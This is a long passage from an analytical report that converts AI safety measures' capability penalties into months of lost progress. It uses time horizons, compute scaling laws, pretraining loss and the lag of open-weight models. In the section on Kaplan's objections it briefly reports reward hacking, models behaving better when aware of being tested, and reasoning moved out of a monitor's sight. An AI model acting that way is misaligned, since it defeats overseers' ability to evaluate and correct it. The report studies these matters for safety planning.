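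| Reliability required | Horizon lost | Months at 3.6 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 27 percent | 1.7 |
| 80 percent | 63 percent | 5.2 |
| 90 percent | all of it | no answer |

The monitor sets a developer back by less than two months at 50 percent reliability and by more than five months at 80 percent. With the monitor, the model does not reach 90 percent reliability on tasks of any length. A safety measure that hurts performance only on long, difficult tasks would reduce the 50 percent horizon more than the 80 percent horizon. Developers should therefore measure both horizons, and those that let agents work without close checking should give more weight to the 80 percent figure.

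Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, doubts that either figure describes real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate 80 percent horizons on tasks that the companies' staff assign. Faisal reports results of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer.

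A gap in level doesn't affect the conversion, because it cancels out of the ratio. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. If that continues, the doubling time on real work is longer than 3.6 months, and halving the horizon is equivalent to losing proportionally more months of progress. Four months of data from one company is too little to estimate how much longer the doubling time is.

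### How the horizon depends on compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the source of the research equation used earlier for chips taken from experiments, connects the time horizon with compute. It treats the horizon Y as some function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Here C is training compute, and A is the same efficiency multiplier as in the research equation. The growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of the compute used for experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's compute, then

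growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each one percent of extra effective compute. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, and halving one halves the other.

The paper checks this on two families of open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The relationship was roughly linear over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. The slope gives γ = 0.454.

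A model that needs k times the compute therefore has a horizon k^−0.454 times as long. Doubling the compute requirement shortens the horizon by 27 percent, and multiplying the requirement by 4.6 halves it. At g = 15, a factor of 4.6 corresponds to 6.8 months of progress, close to the long-run doubling time of 6.4 months.

The agreement does not hold at the recent pace, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. If γ were still 0.454, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year. More likely, γ has risen, because reinforcement learning on long tasks lengthens the horizon more for the same compute than 2024 training did. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (g = 15), γ would have to be about 0.85. The doubled training run sets progress back by 1.6 months if effective compute grows 160-fold a year, but by 3.1 months if γ has risen instead.

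### Delays, and a penalty paid every year

The paper then models a slowdown in compute growth, using OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth falls off after about 2028. Tasks of one month at 50 percent reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, they arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. If γ declines as compute grows, as the levelling off suggests it might, even one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two. With GPT-6 Astra already at about a work week, these dates look far too late, but more distant milestones are still delayed more, because more of the time before them falls in the slow period.

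If compute growth halved tomorrow, the doubling time would rise from its current 3.6 months to 7.2. Going from a work week to a work month of 170 hours takes about two doublings, so it would take 7.5 months longer than at the current pace. Going from a work week to a work year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, so the delay would be 20 months.

The delay from a safety method that continually uses compute depends on whether it lowers the amount of compute left for research or slows that amount's growth. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate through 2025. Based on that record, losing a given percentage of all research compute, including compute for experiments, shortens the horizon by about the same percentage. A method that permanently takes a tenth of this compute therefore shortens the horizon by about a tenth, which is a constant lag of about a month on the long-run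 trend. If the method takes a further tenth of what is left each year, perhaps because larger models need more checking, it slows growth, and the developer falls about another month behind every year.

By the same reasoning, a method that doubles the compute needed for everything halves the horizon, while one that doubles only the compute needed for the training run shortens it by 27 percent. The full effect takes some months to appear because the developer still has the algorithms it found before adopting the method.

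All of this assumes that compute is the only input to research. The effect is smaller if human researchers are also an input. With the paper's estimates for OpenAI, halving the compute for everything then shortens the horizon by about a third instead of a half, and halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by 45 percent instead of 50. The model also assumes that AI systems doing research won't speed up progress without more compute. If they do, a penalty on those systems could matter more than a penalty on chips.

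### Counting money instead of hours

METR gives models enough tokens (the units of text they read and write) for their success rate to stop rising, so a safety method that doubles a model's running cost without changing its answers does not change its time horizon. METR proposed the expenditure horizon in July 2026 to account for such costs. It applies to problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. Agents tend to achieve more than people on small budgets and less on large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement.

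METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI judge suggested that each 1 percent improvement in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. AI agents then worked on the same problem with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use. The expenditure horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. It was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which made no real progress.

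A cost penalty stretches the agent's curve along the money axis, since every improvement now costs more. METR judged that making its agents cheaper would hardly change the result, but making them dearer is another matter. METR also calculated the horizons for human costs of $1,000 and $10,000 per 1 percent. Multiplying the agent's costs by 2.5 is equivalent to dividing the human cost by 2.5 and then multiplying the resulting horizon by 2.5, so those figures show what a penalty would do:

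| Total cost of the agent's work | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $3,600 | $2,350 |
| Unchanged | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| 2.5 times | $300 | $400 |

Cutting the cost of Opus 4.8 to a quarter raises its time horizon by 9 percent, while raising the cost 2.5-fold lowers the horizon by 91 percent. The agents' later improvements are worth paying for only while they cost less than improvements made by a person, and a large enough penalty makes them all too expensive at once.

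Most safety methods would have a milder effect in this test, because experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. Doubling the cost of the model would raise the total by only 10 to 30 percent.

None of these dollar figures converts into months yet, because horizons that start at zero have no doubling time and METR tested only six models on one problem. The measure also stops working once agents beat people at every budget. For that situation, a METR survey of metrics includes the ratio of human cost to agent cost for a fixed result. Doubling the agent's running cost halves this ratio. If the price of a fixed result falls 3.22-fold a year, as one estimate found for science questions, a developer would need about seven months of falling prices to offset the doubling. This is the time needed to regain the old price for work the model can already do, and the model's time horizon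 may not have fallen at all.

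## A higher pretraining loss

METR can measure a time horizon only on a finished model, but researchers can compute pretraining loss much earlier, on the raw model before post-training. The model reads text that it did not train on and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If the model gives "chocolate" a 40 percent probability after the first three words, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.4, or 0.92. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over every token in the text.

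GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's latest models, has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's test text. This corresponds to a typical probability of 46.7 percent for the correct token. A safety measure that raised the loss by 0.01 would lower that probability to 46.3 percent. This small change could equal anywhere from a few weeks to several months of progress.

Researchers like to state penalties as loss partly because loss is sensitive to small differences between models. Benchmark answers are marked right or wrong, so a slightly weaker model may get the same questions right, whereas its loss changes a little on every token. Loss is also easy to measure, since the model only has to read the text and nobody has to mark answers. Suppose two versions of a model typically differ by 0.5 in their loss on a single token. Over a million tokens, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0005, so a penalty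 of 0.01 stands out clearly. The real error is larger, because neighbouring tokens are related and two runs of the same recipe never end at quite the same loss. Even so, a developer can detect damage that would take thousands of benchmark questions to find.

Loss also falls predictably as compute grows, so researchers can use small training runs to forecast the loss of large ones. Kaplan, who opposes using loss as a limit on AI development, still calls it an excellent research tool for this reason.

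### From a loss difference to a compute multiplier

In terms of effective compute C, a simple version of the scaling law for loss introduced earlier is

L = E + a × C^(−α)

Here E is again the floor, and a and α are constants fitted to training runs. More compute can reduce only the part of the loss above the floor, L − E.

A safety measure adds Δ to the loss. An unpenalised model trained with C divided by k has a loss of E + (L − E) × k^α, because cutting compute by a factor of k multiplies the reducible part by k^α. Setting this equal to L + Δ and solving for k gives

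**k = (1 + Δ / (L − E))^(1/α)**

The usual formula then converts k into months.

OpenAI has not published its floor or its exponent. The table uses an exponent of 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers on small models. It also uses a starting loss of 0.76, a penalty of 0.01 and g = 15.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss | Compute multiplier | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.6 |
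| 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.26 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.50 | 1.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 2.55 | 4.1 |

With a floor of 0.5, an increase of 0.01 is 3.8 percent of the reducible loss. Because the exponent is small, the developer needs 50 percent more compute to remove that increase. Removing the same 0.01 takes more compute as models improve, since less of the loss remains above the floor.

A developer that has trained the same recipe at several sizes can fit its own floor and exponent. Outsiders can't, but they can skip the compute multiplier and divide the penalty by the yearly fall in the frontier's loss. This gives the delay directly, but it requires data on the loss of frontier models over time, which no leading company published until November 2026.

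### Two speeds on OpenAI's curve

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). 机器之心 reports that an unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.732.

OpenAI measured all these models on the same text, taken from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the series, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster.

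A penalty of 0.01 is worth 5.5 months at the old pace (0.01 / 0.022 years) and 23 days at the new pace (0.01 / 0.156 years). A company with a three-month lead would have lost all of it to this penalty in 2025 and would lose about a quarter of it now.

The new pace is based on nine months of data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts it at four to ten times the old pace, depending on how one fits the trend. If the old pace stays at 0.022, the penalty is worth between 17 days and six weeks at the new pace.

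Whether the new pace will last depends on what caused it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing capacity that its earlier base models had not needed. If so, the fast fall will end once OpenAI has caught up. A developer estimating a delay in 2027 might then prefer the average rate from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. That rate is about 0.041 a year, so a penalty of 0.01 is equivalent to about three months of progress.

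The flat stretch in loss makes it risky to estimate the lag by looking up when an earlier model had the same loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. A tiny loss penalty could therefore put GPT-5.2 level with a model from early 2023.

Some of the change could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. The figures may also not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artefact explains the curve's shape. Ord also points out that newer models train on more code, which would improve their predictions of OpenAI's codebase more than their general ability.

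### Anthropic's milder acceleration

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve two weeks after OpenAI's. By 机器之心's account, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold. METR thinks the difference may come partly from the years before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's explanation.

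oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that the companies' levels are not comparable, since each measures loss on its own code, and that only the slopes are. Even the slopes need care. Anthropic's values are about a third of OpenAI's, so an increase of 0.01 is 4.2 percent of the loss of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, but only 1.3 percent of GPT-6.2 Astra's. Dividing 0.01 by Anthropic's recent slope gives 2.8 months, which seems much worse than OpenAI's 23 days. For a penalty equal to 1 percent of the loss, the two companies' recent slopes give 20 days for Anthropic and 18 for OpenAI. This comparison works only if the two scales differ mainly in their units, which is uncertain, but it shows why a penalty in loss means little without the test text and the curve that go with it.

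### When loss and capability disagree

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three Anthropic models released over eight months, had the same loss to three decimal places (0.279), although the last was clearly the most capable. They scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3, one of the company's early reasoning models, with a loss of 0.876, well below o3's 0.902. But after further training, GPT-4.5 was the weaker model, scoring 137 on Anthropic's index while o3 scored 149.

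Converting the index gaps into months requires a slope for Anthropic's index, whose scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) uses a recent trend of 29 points a year, from a METR graph of Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models gained an average of about 20 points a year between GPT-4o (127) and GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4). The table gives the months at both slopes for the index, and at slopes of 0.156 and 0.022 a year for OpenAI's loss.

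| Comparison | Loss gap | Months by loss | Index gap | Months by index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet against 3.5 Sonnet | none | level | 10.5 points higher | 4.3 to 6.3 ahead |
| o3 against GPT-4o | 0.002 lower | 0.2 to 1.1 ahead | 22 points higher | 9.1 to 13.2 ahead |
| GPT-4.5 against o3 | 0.026 lower | 2.0 to 14.2 ahead | 12 points lower | 5.0 to 7.2 behind |

Both models in the last comparison date from early 2025, so the old pace of loss improvement fits them better. At that pace, GPT-4.5 was more than a year ahead of o3 on loss but about half a year behind it on the index.

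The choice of index slope is also debatable. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that each company's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. A developer should therefore use the slope of the rival it is racing. But no reasonable slope would reverse the disagreement, because the two gaps have opposite signs.

The main cause is reinforcement learning, which takes place after the pretraining loss is measured. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, 0.904, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. Techkoll reports that METR researchers proposed a related explanation in a preliminary note of December 5. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. A model that gets better at this scores higher on benchmarks even if its loss hardly changes.

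The note was an attempt to explain why neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index rose faster when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points, or 3.6 points for each 0.01 fall in loss. At that rate, a fall of 0.156 a year should by itself add 56 points a year, about twice the index's overall trend. Either the ratio from these two older models is misleading, or a given improvement in loss now adds much less to the index than it did.

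Whether pretraining loss reflects a safety measure's capability penalty depends mostly on the stage of training the measure affects. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text may well raise the loss. Restricting reinforcement learning, or making the model reason more briefly, can't change the pretraining loss, which is measured earlier, though it might remove much of what separates o3 from GPT-4o.

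### Progress at a fixed loss

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how much capability improves at a fixed loss. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, whose base models anyone can download. Ivanov computed each base model's loss on web text, code and other material from after the models' training data ended, and adjusted it for differences in how the models split text into tokens. Ivanov then used a linear regression to predict each reasoning model's ECI score from this loss and the release date.

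At the same loss, models gained 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight reasoning models gained in total, with an interval from 35 to 75 percent. The frontier as a whole gained 16.6 points a year. The regression explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code or web text, which weakens Ord's objection to using code.

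A developer can use this to convert a lag in loss into a lag in capability. If the frontier gains 13.3 points a year and 6.9 of them come from other sources, falling loss accounts for the remaining 6.4, or 48 percent. A model that is one month behind in loss, but just as good in everything else, is therefore about two weeks behind in capability. At OpenAI's new pace, a penalty of 0.01 puts a model 23 days behind in loss, which converts to 11 days in capability.

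The share of progress that comes from lower loss will vary by company and period. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes from OpenAI's curve that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. If lower loss contributed much less than half of that progress, a lag in loss of 5.5 months at the old pace translates to a lag in capability of well under 2.7 months. The lag in loss is an upper limit on the lag in capability as long as post-training is also improving and a weaker base model does not hold post-training back.

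That last condition may not hold. Ivanov's regression adds the effects of loss and time, so it assumes that better post-training helps a weak base model as much as a strong one. If reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base, a higher pretraining loss also reduces the gains from reinforcement learning. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, particularly if companies could no longer improve their base models and had to rely on post-training.

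A developer can also use the 6.9 points to estimate how long recovery would take without improving its base model. If a safety measure lowers a model's ECI score by three points and the pretraining loss stays the same, recovery takes 5.2 months instead of 2.7.

### Pachocki's case and Kaplan's objections

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about whether to use loss to set limits on AI development. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on levels of loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Much of the argument also applies to measuring a capability penalty.

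Pachocki thinks developers mostly harness intelligence produced by one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If so, pretraining loss, a single number describing how well that process went, covers a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody has tested yet. 机器之心 adds that loss does not saturate as benchmarks do, and that developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, a stage that may itself be risky.

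This is useful to a developer testing a new pretraining method, because a change in loss can reveal broad damage that a few benchmarks would miss, before the developer pays for the rest of the training. The weak step is inferring particular abilities from loss. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) used a scaling law for loss to estimate that a model able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of global GDP. Less than three years later, Pachocki reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Commenting on the curve, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

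With a penalty of 0.01, OpenAI would reach 0.70 23 days later at the present pace, or 5.5 months later if the pace fell back. Nobody can confidently say which abilities would be delayed.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. A company that chose between safety measures by their effect on loss could similarly reject a pretraining method that raised loss slightly and accept a restriction on reinforcement learning that reduced capability far more. Holding post-training fixed solves the problem only for measures that do not change post-training.

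The second objection is that a developer can make loss worse without making the finished model worse. It can change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company under a loss limit would sacrifice almost nothing by raising its model's loss. Making a model look weak on the ECI is harder, because the company must either damage its product or lie about the scores.

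A safety researcher can run into this without trying to game anything. A method that adds a safety objective to pretraining, or changes the learning-rate schedule, may raise the loss by 0.01 but leave the model no less capable after post-training. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that contains a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model.

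*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes a subtler version. When a model becomes more confident, its accuracy has to rise by a matching amount or its loss gets worse. Suppose one model chooses correctly between two options 80 percent of the time and always gives its choice 80 percent probability, for a loss of 0.50. Another is right 85 percent of the time but always gives its choice 99 percent probability. Its loss is 0.70 because each mistake adds much more to the loss, though it makes fewer of them. A safety measure that changed only a model's confidence would therefore appear as a capability penalty or gain.

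Kaplan's third objection is that companies unable to improve their base models would put more reinforcement learning into smaller ones. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. Kaplan also compares four recent Claude models that went through post-training together. In automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which might have improved its behaviour.

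A developer whose safety measure raises the loss faces a similar temptation to restore the index score with heavier reinforcement learning. This may work within weeks, but it could also bring back some of the behaviour that the measure was meant to prevent. The relevant delay is the time needed to regain the capability while keeping the safety benefit, and the index score alone would understate it.

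A slightly higher loss can also have a safety benefit, because the model may have to do more of its thinking in text, where a monitor can read it. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls, and Kaplan accepts this. But he argues that better base models also make better monitors, and that limiting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is, on balance, the more dangerous course.

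## The lag of open-weight models, measured on several scales

Loss and the capability index can give estimates of a lag that differ by many months. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, offer a way to check how much measurements of one real gap can differ. Several groups have measured how many months the best of these models trail the best closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls.

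Epoch AI estimated that the lag of open-weight models on the ECI averaged 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025 (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.3) and four months from January to May 2026. It also found that Chinese models, nearly all of them open, trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on the IKEA assembly test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October, measured that lag on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks. A mid-2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions.

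| Models and scale | Period | How the lag is measured | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Time between closed and open models reaching a score, averaged over scores | 3 |
| Open, ECI | January to May 2026 | Time since the frontier last stood level with the best open model, averaged over days | 4 |
| Chinese, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | As above, with scores within one point counted as level | 7 |
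| Open, cyber index | October 2026 | Date when the frontier had the best open model's score | 6–7 |
| Open, IKEA assembly | September 2026 | Scores on one test of 60 photos | 7 |
| Open, nine public benchmarks | Mid-2026 | Time between closed and open models crossing each threshold | 4–6 |
| Open, eight private benchmarks | Mid-2026 | As above | 8–10 |

The longest lag is about three times the shortest. Open models are weaker at some skills than at others, which explains part of the spread. But the first three rows use the same index and many of the same models, so differences in method must also contribute.

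### Eight points in months

Epoch AI also puts the 2026 gap at 8 ECI points, with a 90 percent interval from 7 to 11. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is 6.9 months of progress, not 4 months. Epoch AI says the gap is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart.

Comparing two models shows where the three answers come from. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23, 2026, scored 159.4 in that version of the index. The best open model with a score, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 7.8 points lower at 151.6.

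| Reading | When the frontier stood at Kimi K2.6's level | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by date, close scores count as level | Until early February 2026 | 2.5 |
| Matched by date, close scores don't count | Until November 18, 2025 | 5.1 |
| 7.8 points at 14 a year | Early October 2025, on the trend line | 6.6 |
| Release of GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 8.5 |

The 5.1-month lag is measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score above 151.6. Epoch AI uses a looser rule for its headline figure. It refits the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the refits. The first row is based on the assumption that this rule makes Kimi K2.6 level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points higher. The lag is then measured from the next record, set by GPT-5.3 Codex on February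 5. From January to May, requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag from four months to six, so most of the difference between 4 and 6.9 months comes from the treatment of ties.

The loose rule is reasonable for deciding whether an open model might have caught up, since the scores are noisy. But it is poor for measuring a safety penalty, because it might miss a loss of two or three points that a side-by-side test would detect.

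A strict match by date is better except for small penalties and forecasts, which suit the trend better. Strict matching would date penalised models scoring 151 and 153 to the same day, November 18, 2025, because the frontier jumped past both levels that day. For a gap as large as eight points, the two methods give similar answers (about seven months from the trend and six from the strict match), which is some reassurance about both.

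The time between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is how long one company took to gain about eight points, and it includes the three months after August 2025 when the frontier hardly moved. If the penalised model scores slightly higher than GPT-5, its lag includes all of that flat period if it is dated to GPT-5's release, but none of it if it is dated to the release of the next model to set a record.

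The choice of example also matters. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the average gap of 7 points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which were released 3.7 months apart. The gap in the later comparison is one point larger but spans more than twice the time. By May 2026, new data had raised o3's score on the index from 144.2 to 147.3, putting it less than three points behind GPT-5 rather than about seven.

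Averaging over days adds a further complication because the lag grows until a better open model appears. The method measures how old the open model's level of ability is on each day, so Kimi K2.6's strict lag had grown from 5.1 months to 6.3 by May 28, although neither it nor GPT-5.5 Pro had changed. A developer weighing a safety method usually wants the lag on the day training finishes.

### Why the Chinese lag looks twice as long

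Epoch AI notes that the gap between Chinese and American models closely resembles the gap between open and closed models. Yet over nearly the same years, the Chinese-American gap averages 7 months and the open-closed gap averages 3.5 months.

Some of the difference is real, because Meta's open Llama models were ahead of Chinese models until about the middle of 2024. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. When Llama 3.1-405B came out that July, it was roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. On the 17 benchmarks, too, restricting the comparison to Chinese models makes a notable difference only before the release of Llama 3.1.

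The rest probably comes from the different rules for counting two models as equal. The Chinese comparison requires them to be within one ECI point, while the open-model comparison allows any difference that is not statistically significant. Llama 3.1-405B scored two points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it counts as level with Sonnet under the open-model rule but behind it under the rule for Chinese models.

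Near the end of 2025, raising the margin from one point to 1.5 would have shortened the measured lag by 84 days. Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 145.3, and o3 scored 146.8. With a margin of one point, Qwen3-Max had not caught up with o3, so its level dated to just before o3's release in April 2025. With a margin of 1.5 points, it would have caught up, and its level would have dated to just before Grok 4's release in July.

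At 14 points a year, a 1.5-point difference is only about 39 days of progress, but a rule that ignores it can shorten the measured lag by more than that. Reporting that a safety measure has "no significant effect" can therefore be misleading.

### The same model on different tasks

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model, on June 16, 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), finds the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a lag of six months by release date. On cybersecurity, it finds the model similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of a little over four months.

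In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute also compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. The two models performed about equally on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, each testing a specific skill, which implies a lag of four months. The institute then had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2.

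AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the cyber skill for the next step or can't sustain a long plan. If a safety measure makes a model worse at long tasks, a developer that tests the model only on short ones may miss most of the capability penalty.

The largest disagreement over GLM-5.2 is about programming. Z.ai placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which implies a lag of two months or less. CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark that tests translating programs into other programming languages, which implies a lag of more than four months. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, they scored 75.3 and 81.0 percent, respectively.

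Results for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, ranged even more widely when it came out in July, from slightly ahead of the frontier to about half a year behind it, depending on the test. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that those two models were only 37 and 7 days old, respectively, but questions whether the headline results mean what they seem to. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models on cybersecurity. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guesses an overall lag of six months and considers four the minimum.

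### Public and private benchmarks

The 17-benchmark comparison measures how long after a closed model first crosses a score threshold an open model does the same. The thresholds are usually 5 percentage points apart, and the comparison includes about 110 such crossings. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that the open model DeepSeek-R1 crossed 4.3 months later.

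Open models lagged much longer on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that they still had not matched the same advance after 11 months.

The likely explanation is that open developers fit their models more closely to public benchmarks, either on purpose or because test questions end up in their training data. If so, a lag measured from public scores is too short. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate may understate the true gap.

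Private benchmarks also have errors, some of which make the lag look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where faulty setups can lower the scores. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, which may have helped closed models reach thresholds early. The first model to cross a threshold has often been a little lucky, which favours closed models if testers run more of them. The true lag could therefore be somewhat shorter than 8 to 10 months.

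Doubling a safety penalty just because it came from a public benchmark would be wrong. The lag is longer on private tests because two groups of developers prepare differently for benchmarks. A developer comparing two versions of its own model has trained both in the same way, so most of this bias cancels. The bias returns if the developer retrains the safer version on benchmark-like problems to recover the lost points, or dates the safer version by other companies' scores. A private test that neither version was trained for avoids the problem.

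### How the choice of benchmarks changes the trend

Combining benchmarks doesn't settle how large the lag is, because the result depends on how they are combined. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the lag of open models would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the calculation on 18 benchmarks from the same company and found that the average lag stayed almost constant at just under five months.

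The date has now passed, and Dborin was right to distrust the headline trend. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Lag estimates for older models differ just as much between scales. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* uses a different set of benchmarks for each period to suit the models of the time. On its benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 was the first open model to match GPT-4o, in December 2024, more than seven months after GPT-4o's release. On the ECI, Llama 3.1-405B came within half a point of GPT-4o only ten weeks after that release.

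### Three metrics that sped up and one that did not

These comparisons all look for the date when the frontier had a certain score. Using a trend to convert points into months adds another difficulty, because progress doesn't speed up on all scales at the same time. In April 2026, Epoch AI examined four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each curve predicted results from the following months.

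Progress on the first three metrics had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line with no acceleration fitted best.

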